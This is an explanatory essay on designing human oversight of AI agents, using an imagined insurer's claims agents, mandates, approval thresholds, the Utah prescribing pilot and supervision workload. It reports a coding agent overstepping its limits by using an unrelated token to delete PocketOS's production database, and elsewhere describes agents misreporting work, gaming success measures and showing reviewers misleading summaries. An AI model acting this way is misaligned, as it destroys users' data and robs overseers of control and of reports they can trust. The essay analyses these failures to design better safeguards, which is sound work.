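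A deceptive document can still influence choices that the mandate leaves open. If a policy names both a tenant's account and the landlord's, a forged letter might lead the agent to pay the wrong one. The condition about named accounts is also only as secure as the policy records. If the intake agent can update bank details when a customer emails, a thief could use a convincing email to put his own account on the policy, and the payment would pass every check. The insurer therefore has to keep all its agents from changing the records that the check relies on.

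The head of claims can withdraw the mandate before the 24 hours are up. Withdrawing it makes the checking software refuse new payments but doesn't recover money already paid. Wei and Xiong would limit standing authority to actions that somebody can undo, and would require fresh human approval for a grant that covers payments or disclosures. A mandate that she signs each morning arguably meets this requirement, while one that renews automatically doesn't. They also point out that separate grants can add up. If she issued a second £20,000 mandate at noon, the agent could pay out £40,000 in a day, so the insurer also needs a limit across all its mandates.

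Much of this is missing in practice. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software. About two in five required no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Engineers also have not agreed on a standard for giving agents limited authority. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide to the competing proposals, reports that two groups independently named theirs AAuth. Payments have their own protocols. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes one from Google, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. A common standard matters most when an agent deals with other companies, because they have to be able to read its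 mandate.

### Authority for sub-agents

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or instructs. After a storm, for instance, the payment agent might start one sub-agent each for home, motor and travel claims. The rule for their authority has two parts. Each sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of its parent's, and the budgets of all the sub-agents together must not exceed what the parent has left. If the parent has permissions P and a remaining budget B, and its sub-agents have permissions P₁ to Pₙ and budgets b₁ to bₙ, then

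Pᵢ ⊆ P for every sub-agent i, and b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states both parts and adds that a sub-agent's authority must not outlast its parent's.

Suppose the payment agent has spent £5,000 by noon and has £15,000 left. It can give its sub-agents £8,000, £4,000 and £3,000. It can also set a tighter limit for one of them, such as £250 a claim, but none may pay more than £400 a claim or pay an account that isn't on the policy. If the home sub-agent needs to pay a builder directly, a person has to grant that authority, because the payment agent doesn't have it.

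The second part of the rule is necessary because a parent agent could satisfy the first part by copying its whole mandate to each sub-agent. Three sub-agents with £15,000 each would have the same permissions as their parent but could spend £45,000 between them. The limit per claim must also apply to the sub-agents' combined payments, or two sub-agents could each pay £400 on one claim.

Software can check the permissions by following the chain of grants back to the person who made the first one. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the software verifies that each grant has a genuine signature, is no wider than the one above it and has not been revoked. Revoking the payment agent's mandate therefore disables all three sub-agents.

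Budgets are harder to enforce because they change while the agents work. If £400 remains in a shared budget and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, each may find enough for its own payment and pay, even if the two payments together exceed £400. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this problem with agents spending money on calls to language models. The agents exceeded their budget in all 30 runs without coordination, but never did so when they shared a counter that only one of them could use at a time. This fix is old and simple, but developers forget it. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly from public bug reports. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is.

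The software also has to check each payment against the limit before making it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports 50 trials with a chain of three agents, in which the budgets handed out never totalled more than the parent's. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. A payment agent with a limit of £20,000 would pay out £28,000 if it overshot by the same proportion.

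*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how even a correct check can fail when a reply goes missing. A sub-agent sends the last £400 in the budget, but the bank's confirmation never arrives. The software eventually assumes that the payment has failed and returns the £400 to the budget, and a second sub-agent spends it. Then the first payment goes through, and the insurer has paid £20,400 from a £20,000 budget. The solution is to keep the £400 reserved until the bank confirms whether the payment went through, however long that takes. This leaves some money idle, but that seems worthwhile to keep spending within the limit.

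A parent agent might also approve requests that it shouldn't. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, rules this out by sending every request for approval to the human principal. A person must also sign the policy of each new sub-agent. This is a sensible safeguard for three sub-agents, but signing policies for three hundred would take up much of a person's working time.

### The PocketOS incident

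PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company lost data on 24 April 2026, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). Its founder, Jer Crane, had given a routine task to a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes away from the live system.

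According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed a token, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. He didn't know that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deletion. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production database, which held the live data customers depended on, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

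On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

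Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reporting that the company recovered the customer's database with all its data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane writes that users can't restrict Railway's tokens to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS had the broadest kind of token and lists several narrower ones, including a project token that users can confine to one environment. He concedes, though, that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. A token confined to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion. But Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for outside apps that users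 log in to, so Crane may be right that he couldn't have made a token for domains alone.

Nearly every step of the mechanism was missing. The agent used a token that Crane had created for something else, so Railway couldn't distinguish the agent's command from one sent by PocketOS's own scripts. Crane had intended the token to be used only for domains, but the token itself didn't include that limit. Railway's software checked that the token was valid, but had no mandate to compare the command with. The token was also long-lived. It could in principle have been revoked, but nine seconds was too short for anyone to notice the mistake and do so.

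The agent's written instructions told it never to run destructive or irreversible commands on the code repository unless the user asked. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them, but Crane confirms that the rules match Cursor's documentation and his own project's settings. He calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits built into the tokens and the interface that executes commands. South and colleagues had argued much the same fifteen months earlier.

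The insurer could make this mistake even with a carefully written mandate. A mandate limits only what an agent does with the credentials issued with it. If somebody has left the bank password in a shared folder, any agent that can read the folder can pay any sum to anyone. Finding and removing stray credentials is therefore as important as writing the mandate.

Railway has since added a 48-hour delay before deletions through its programming interface become final, as its dashboard already had. The delay also protects against mistakes that a mandate would allow, and the insurer could similarly hold payments overnight. Public descriptions of agents seldom cover this kind of protection. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Forty clearly described how agents get access to tools, but only two clearly described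 how anyone could recover from a wrong action. Companies may have recovery procedures that they don't publish.

### What permissions cannot express

A mandate limits what an agent may do but largely leaves open how the agent should do it. The payment agent could respect every limit and still pay the easiest claims first, even though its instructions are to pay vulnerable customers first. It could also report that it had compared an invoice with the policy when it had never opened the invoice.

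*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of this sort from the user's point of view. It analyses 163,487 posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, many of them for programmers. It counts cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, but not cases in which the agent simply lacked the ability. A language model identified 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of the posts. The paper's taxonomy, called MANDATE after the names of its seven groups, has 23 types of failure. In the paper, "mandate" means the user's expectations of how the work should go, which is much broader than a written grant of authority.

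The table gives each group's share of the reported failures and applies it to the insurer. The examples and the last column are interpretations, not findings of the study.

| Group | Share | Possible case at the insurer | What a mandate can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | The fraud-screening agent rereads one file all night | Cap the cost |
| Departing from instructions or a plan | 26.8% | The valuation agent skips a price table | Require some steps |
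| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The intake agent reports an email it never sent | Very little |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% | An agent asked for advice on a claim settles it | Block many cases |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | The valuation agent presents a guess as certain | Nothing |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | A customer receives a neighbour's file | Block many cases |
| Gaming a measure of success | 1.9% | An agent closes claims early to look fast | Very little |

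Permissions are most relevant to the reports about authority and exposed information, which make up about 18% of the total, though some of these are complaints about agents that asked for permission too often. Spending caps help with the largest group of reports, but only after an agent has wasted the whole budget.

A mandate can turn some instructions about method into conditions. Wei and Xiong let a grant include obligations, such as getting a manager's approval before the agent sends a report. The insurer's software could likewise block a payment until the file contains a fraud score. The software can check that the score is there, but not whether the fraud-screening agent read the documents carefully.

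The shares describe what people chose to post, so they don't show how often each failure happens. To investigate this, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each user read short scenarios for five of the types and said whether they had experienced something similar, which gave 14 to 17 answers per type. Fifteen of the 17 people asked about agents that give in to the user against the evidence had encountered one, while only one of the 14 asked about exposure of information had experienced it. The survey ranking barely correlated with the Reddit ranking. The 18% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many failures better permissions would prevent, and the survey has too few answers per type to provide an estimate either.

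The survey still gives a good reason to use permissions. Across the 23 types of failure, users tended to rate those they thought would be harder to notice as more severe (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing security controls as most severe, followed by exposing information. Both were among the failures users reported least often, though they may have missed some cases. Permissions seem to help most with failures that are rare, serious and easy to overlook, although many of the ratings came from people who had only imagined the failure.

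Mittal and colleagues also asked users what they would do about each failure. The most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the proposals. Users tended to suggest tighter permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority, and checking the work themselves when it had misreported what it had done. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose new permissions, while those who had experienced one were more likely to propose new instructions and more manual checking.

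One user had thrown away an agent's work and redone it, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious. This user now reads the record of changes before accepting any work, instead of trusting the agent's summary. Similarly, a supervisor at the insurer would open the claim file and compare the invoice with the policy herself, which would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

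## Deciding which actions need a human decision

A supervisor who opens every claim file has no time for anything else, so she has to decide which of the agents' actions to check and how. The main options catch different mistakes.

| Form of review | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | A wrong goal, method or group of customers | Mistakes in carrying out a sound plan |
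| Approve an action | A wrong sum or payee, before the money leaves | Patterns across many actions, and things the agent never proposed |
| Watch and interrupt | Work that gradually goes off course | Anything too fast for the watcher, or that looks normal |
| Review a batch | Duplicates and inconsistent treatment | Harm that happens before the review |
| Inspect a sample | The rate of ordinary mistakes | Most individual mistakes and nearly all rare ones |

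After the river flood, for example, the insurer's out-of-date map left two streets without advances. A supervisor approving every payment would have found nothing wrong, because each one went to the right household and the missing households never produced a request. Someone reviewing the plan could have asked how old the map was, and someone looking at a whole day's payments might have noticed the gap. But a person reviewing the plan can't foresee that the valuation agent will misread a £93 invoice as £390 three days later.

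Watching an agent as it works helps when problems develop slowly, such as when a fraud-screening agent keeps rereading one file. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which disappeared in nine seconds. A supervisor who inspects one payment in ten has a 90% chance of missing any particular bad payment, but after a few months she will have a fair estimate of how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes. She needs that estimate to decide how much of the other kinds of review to do.

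Products often combine several checks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research, describes some of these products (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to watch it work, and it declined some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, reject or edit a proposed action. By editing, the insurer's supervisor could correct the £390 to £93 without turning down a valid claim.

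### What an approval point needs

An approval screen may give a person little control. Shi and DiFranzo name four requirements for overseeing an agent while it is running: a limit on its authority, a check before its action has consequences, an independent basis for the reviewer's judgement, and the power to stop the action.

Without a limit on its authority, the payment agent could bypass the approval screen by sending money through another tool. The check also has to come before every consequence that matters. If the intake agent promises a customer £380 by email before the supervisor has seen the request, she can't take back that promise by refusing the payment.

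Independent evidence is probably the easiest requirement to neglect. If the agent's request reads only "invoice matches policy", the supervisor sees just the claim she is supposed to check. She needs the invoice and the policy themselves, and ordinary software should fetch them so that the agent can't choose what she sees. The agent's summary could be deliberately misleading as well as mistaken. Bengio and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

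Finally, the system has to block the payment if the supervisor refuses it or doesn't respond. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The supervisor also needs enough time to use it and a manager who won't penalise her for causing delays.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a product meets these requirements. Of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions. Only six made clear where the checkpoints were, and only four made clear whether whoever validates the work is independent of the agent.

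### When a review is worth its cost

Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people (response to a US government consultation, cited by Bengio and colleagues). A short calculation shows why impact and uncertainty both matter and how to weigh them against each other.

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss that nobody can recover if it is, d the chance that a reviewer notices, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the insurer expects to lose p × L on each action. With one, it pays c every time and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L through mistakes the reviewer misses. The review is worthwhile if c + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to

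p × L × d > c.

Suppose 1% of payments are wrong, the supervisor notices 60% of the wrong ones, and each review takes five minutes of her time, which costs £2.50 at £30 an hour. The break-even loss is £2.50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6), or about £417. The £400 limit in the payment agent's mandate is therefore about right if the insurer recovers none of the money from wrong payments. If it usually gets half the money back, it can let payments of up to about £833 through without review.

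A single limit for all claims is rather crude, because the error rate, p, varies between claims. If 5% of payments on claims flagged for possible fraud are wrong, the break-even loss for those claims falls to about £83. Unnecessary refusals also cost money. If the supervisor holds up 2% of correct payments and each delay costs £20, every review costs about 40p more, and the break-even loss at the original error rate rises to about £483.

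The insurer can estimate p from a sample of past payments, and d by planting faulty claims and counting how many the supervisor stops. However, d may fall when she has more to review, because people who approve many requests tend to stop examining them. If she noticed only 20% of mistakes, the break-even loss would be £1,250. Sending her lots of small payments may therefore make her worse at catching large mistakes.

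L must also include losses to customers for the calculation to give a sensible answer. An insurer that counts only its own money will review overpayments and ignore underpayments, although being paid £600 too little may be a much bigger problem for a family with a flooded kitchen than paying £600 too much is for the insurer.

The same reasoning explains why plans deserve so much attention. Reviewing 3,000 flood payments one by one would cost £7,500. Suppose reviewing the plan behind them costs £60, the plan has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the reviewer would notice the flaw half the time. The review is worthwhile if the flaw would cost more than £2,400, or 80p per household. It doesn't replace checks on the payments.

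### Actions that need a fixed rule

The break-even calculation works for small losses that recur thousands of times, because the insurer has data on them and the results average out. It is a poor guide to whether an agent may delete the claims archive. Suppose the loss L would be £50 million and the chance p of a wrong deletion is one in a million. With d at 0.6, p × L × d is £30, so a £2.50 review is worthwhile. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the figure is 30p and the review costs more than it saves. The insurer has no realistic way to find out which estimate is right, and an attacker could make both irrelevant by tricking the agent into deleting the archive.

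A review by a supervisor who misses 40% of mistakes would also leave much of the danger in place. Even if the average outcome is favourable, a company that has already lost everything can't benefit from later gains.

For such actions, the insurer needs rules that apply regardless of anyone's estimates. It can withhold the credentials for deleting the archive from every agent. It can require two approvals, which would cut the share of missed mistakes from 40% to 16% if the two people judge independently. Or it can delay the effect, as Railway now does with deletions, so that somebody can still cancel an otherwise irreversible action.

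Bengio and colleagues quote Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, which has four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. The trigger for unusual behaviour covers cases that nobody thought to list. If the payment agent pays 200 claims in a minute, the software should pause it even if every payment is under £400. Ordinary software should apply these triggers wherever it can, because an agent that misjudges the importance of an action won't ask for approval.

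### Letting an agent earn autonomy

An insurer that has just installed a valuation agent knows little about p, so it has good reason to review almost everything. As evidence accumulates, the insurer can review less. Graduated autonomy means relaxing approval requirements in stages as an agent's record justifies it.

In Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus's companion report, Bengio and colleagues recommend that people make decisions at defined points in a long task, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because they can't approve every step. They say developers should build ways for the agent to pause and ask, and should use data on its performance to decide when to relax the requirements. The company that deploys the agent chooses the mix of approval, live monitoring, batch review and help from AI. If an agent delegates to sub-agents, whoever runs the coordinating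 software should oversee the whole chain.

The principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify the hardest part, which is how many cases or how low an error rate would justify the next stage. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance lags behind how companies grant autonomy in practice.

A company also needs a way to describe the stages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out five levels, based on the same user roles that Staufer and colleagues used to grade products. In the claims department, they might look like this:

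1. As an operator, the supervisor values each claim and the agent looks up prices when she asks.
2. As a collaborator, she shares the claims with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
3. As a consultant, she leaves the valuing to the agent, which asks her how generous to be about old carpets.
4. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her consent to a consequential step.
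5. As an observer, she can read its log and switch it off, but nothing else.

An approver ranks below a consultant in influence because, by the time the supervisor approves a payment, the agent has already decided which prices to use and which documents matter. A consultant can still affect those choices.

The Institute's essay proposes that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these would require a new certificate, though a small change might need only a quick check. This is a problem for graduated autonomy because, if the insurer's supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, much of the agent's record may expire before it is long enough to be useful evidence.

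Zhu and Cai object to ranking agents on a single scale. They distinguish how much authority an agent has, how long its task and credentials last, and how directly its actions affect the world. A good record on small payments might justify a mandate that lasts a week instead of a day, but it is weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with large ones. Under what they call justified delegation, a company widens an agent's scope only where it has evidence that the agent's authority is bounded, that it can detect failures and recover from them, and that human control works.

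In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani gives programmers similar advice. His scale has six levels, from an agent that suggests edits to a manager agent that directs many others and involves people only in exceptional cases. He recommends raising autonomy in one respect at a time and basing the level on how well people can verify the work. The type of task is a poor guide to the right level, because an agent rewriting a payment system with strong tests and an easy way to undo changes may deserve more autonomy than one writing documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

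### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying graduated autonomy in medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne, and the company says it is the first in the United States with a state regulator's authorisation. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults in Utah confirm their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

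According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI system in the pilot can choose only from preapproved treatments, all of them topical, and doesn't treat severe acne.

Human review loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches them. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician checks a weekly sample.

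ABC News, quoting the company, reports some details differently. In its version, two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and the sample in the third is 10% of prescriptions each month. Physicians also continue to review every case involving a side effect or escalation. The second-stage reviews are at least weekly, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology reports that they are daily.

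The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before 28 December 2026. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol, so the company can't relax the checks by itself. This safeguard is useful because the company saves money on every review it drops, which gives it a reason to judge its own record generously.

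Only the first stage has an approval point. In the second, a patient may have used the wrong cream for several days before a physician sees her case. The physician can still stop the treatment, which is probably good enough for a mild cream but would not be for a drug that can do serious harm in one dose. In the third, most bad prescriptions will escape review unless the patient notices something. A patient whose rash isn't acne may not know she has anything to report.

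By the usual statistical standard, 100 faultless prescriptions in a row rule out an error rate above about 3%. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. When p is 1%, the chance is 37%, so a system that gets one prescription in a hundred wrong would quite often pass. As a rule of thumb, n faultless cases rule out error rates above 3 ÷ n. Ruling out rates above 0.6% would therefore take 500 faultless cases, and ruling out rates above one in a thousand would take about 3,000.

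Even this assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, 100 cases with no noticed errors rule out only error rates above about 5%. Rare harms are even harder to detect. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing among 500 patients, so a requirement of no serious adverse events would rarely reveal it.

The pilot's target is 95% agreement, so the system would meet it if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, although its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Nolla Health says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases before the pilot began, so the target is slightly below its reported performance. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams without either being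 wrong, or may agree and both be wrong.

An earlier pilot in Utah requires more cases at each stage. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for diabetes and depression. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. An error-free run of 250 cases would rule out error rates above about 1.2%. It makes sense to demand more evidence for these drugs than for acne creams, although a renewal only repeats a doctor's earlier decision.

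The state's agreement with Nolla Health lasts 12 months and explicitly doesn't endorse the technology. The agreement can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### How users relax their checks

Utah's stages were in writing before the first patient signed up, whereas users of coding agents can relax their checks whenever they like. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how they do so, using two sources of data from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers could follow whole sessions. They also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, but could see only each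 call and its context, not the whole session. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

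Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the data fit other explanations too. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the beginning.

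More importantly, users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the mistakes users missed, so the study provides no estimate of d for people who watch instead of approving.

People were involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. For complex work, p is probably higher, but each review also takes longer and may catch less, so the break-even calculation could justify either more or less checking. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from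 more experienced users.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for every irreversible action would rarely interrupt most agents. However, it would constantly interrupt the insurer's payment agent, whose only job is making payments, so the insurer also needs spending limits and an overnight delay.

Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its argument doesn't depend on that interest. The bigger problem is that the evidence on experienced users comes from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

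Some later evidence suggests that programmers have kept more control over plans than over individual steps. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and Osmani reports that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

Agents also create some approval points by stopping to ask. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asked for approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same.

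This helps a supervisor who can't watch everything, but it depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. A valuation agent may well ask whether a fitted carpet counts as part of the building, but it won't ask if it has misread the invoice and is confident about the figure. The payment software therefore still has to enforce the £400 limit.

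## How many agents one person can supervise

Approval points take up a supervisor's time, so an insurer that keeps adding agents will eventually send her requests faster than she can answer them. Robotics researchers ran into the same limit when they wanted one person to direct several machines at once, for example in a search for disaster victims. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it works well with nobody attending to it. The other quantity is the interaction time (IT), which is how long a person then needs to set it going again. While one machine works unattended, the person can deal with NT/IT others. Counting the first machine as well,

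number of machines ≈ NT/IT + 1.

Suppose each of the insurer's valuation agents works for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of the supervisor's time. She can attend to nine others before the first one needs her again, so the estimate is 10 agents.

Whether to add the 1 depends on whether the machine keeps working during the interaction. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), point out that a car keeps moving while its driver steers, whereas a factory robot stands still while somebody sets it up. If a valuation agent stops whenever the supervisor deals with it, she can keep only nine working while she deals with the tenth.

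In practice the number tends to be lower. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users redirected robots early when they saw trouble coming, and often gave them short errands because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. It found that both of the usual formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. A supervisor who has caught the valuation agent reading £93 as £390 may well start checking it every ten minutes, which lowers the estimate from ten agents to about four, even if the agent hasn't changed.

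Interaction time also grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, working out the problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and so does recalling if the robots' situations differ. If supervising nine agents raises the supervisor's interaction time from three minutes to four, the estimate falls below eight agents. If she needs five minutes to compare an invoice with the policy properly, the estimate is about six.

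### Waiting for an answer

Even with three-minute answers, ten agents would be too many unless their requests arrived at perfectly even intervals. The supervisor can answer 20 requests an hour, and ten agents with two requests an hour each would send her exactly 20. She would have no slack to catch up after a busy spell. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for requests that arrive at random and take a random time to answer:

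mean time to clear a request = 1/(capacity − arrivals).

Five agents make 10 requests an hour, so a request takes on average 1/(20 − 10) of an hour, or six minutes, including the three the supervisor spends on it. With nine agents making 18 requests an hour, the average rises to half an hour, and about one request in ten would take more than 69 minutes. With 80% more agents, the insurer's requests take five times as long, although the supervisor still has six free minutes in every hour.

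This crude model treats the agents as identical and assumes that the supervisor answers in order of arrival, never tires and has no other work. The result also depends on how much answer times vary. If every answer took exactly three minutes, the average wait for an answer with nine agents would be 16.5 minutes instead of 30. A storm that brings hundreds of similar claims on one morning would make waits longer than the formula gives.

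The most important assumption is that requests keep coming at the same rate no matter how many are unanswered. That is roughly right if an agent puts a claim aside and starts on the next one. If the agent stops until it gets an answer, fewer new requests arrive when the queue is long, and the waits are much shorter. The last column of the table shows this case, again with random times averaging 27 and three minutes.

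| Agents | Requests an hour if nobody had to wait | Mean time to clear a request if agents carry on | Mean time if agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 18 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | Grows without limit | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | Grows without limit | 33 minutes |

With ten agents that stop, the supervisor is still idle about 17% of the time because sometimes none of them needs her, so an eleventh agent would add some output. This probably explains why, in the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest team one person could manage always equalled or exceeded the usual estimate. The size of that team depended on how much the times varied and on the order in which the person served the robots.

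But adding agents soon stops increasing output. The supervisor can restart at most 20 agents an hour, which is enough to keep nine working, so if the insurer gives her 20 agents, about 11 are idle at any moment. Olsen and Wood call this levelling-off a plateau, and warn that surplus robots can make results worse if they still need attention. The formula is best read as the most agents one person can keep usefully at work, since anyone can switch on more.

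A supervisor can easily shorten the queue by being a little less careful. If the supervisor with nine agents spends two minutes on each request instead of three, she can answer 30 an hour, and the average time from request to answer falls from 30 minutes to five. She would see the improvement the same day, but the mistakes she missed might not be discovered for months.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

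Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving its employees agents to direct. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects on the company's workforce. The researchers combined personnel records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, internal messages and hiring scorecards with interviews of 17 employees, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). They also followed individual employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools.

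By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct, were working six hours for every hour those employees worked. Including agents that run entirely by themselves would raise that figure. The ratio measures how much work the agents did and would be the same if nobody had checked any of it, so it doesn't show that one person can supervise six agents.

In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude waiting for people's input. A valuation agent that works for 27 minutes at a stretch would have to wait 108 minutes each time to reach that share, far longer than any wait in the table for nine agents that stop. Some of this waiting may have nothing to do with overload, since an agent also waits when an employee goes into a meeting with a session open.

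Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, makes the good point that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle employee, who is still paid in full, so a company might sensibly start several agents and return to them when convenient. The insurer should worry less about idle agents than about delays to claimants, such as a family waiting for money to replace a kitchen.

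Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week. Hochstein gives the weekly hours by team: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At that speed, 424 hours is more than six million words, most of which would not be worth an engineer's time to read. The calculation rules out reading everything as a method of supervision, though it doesn't show that people read too little.

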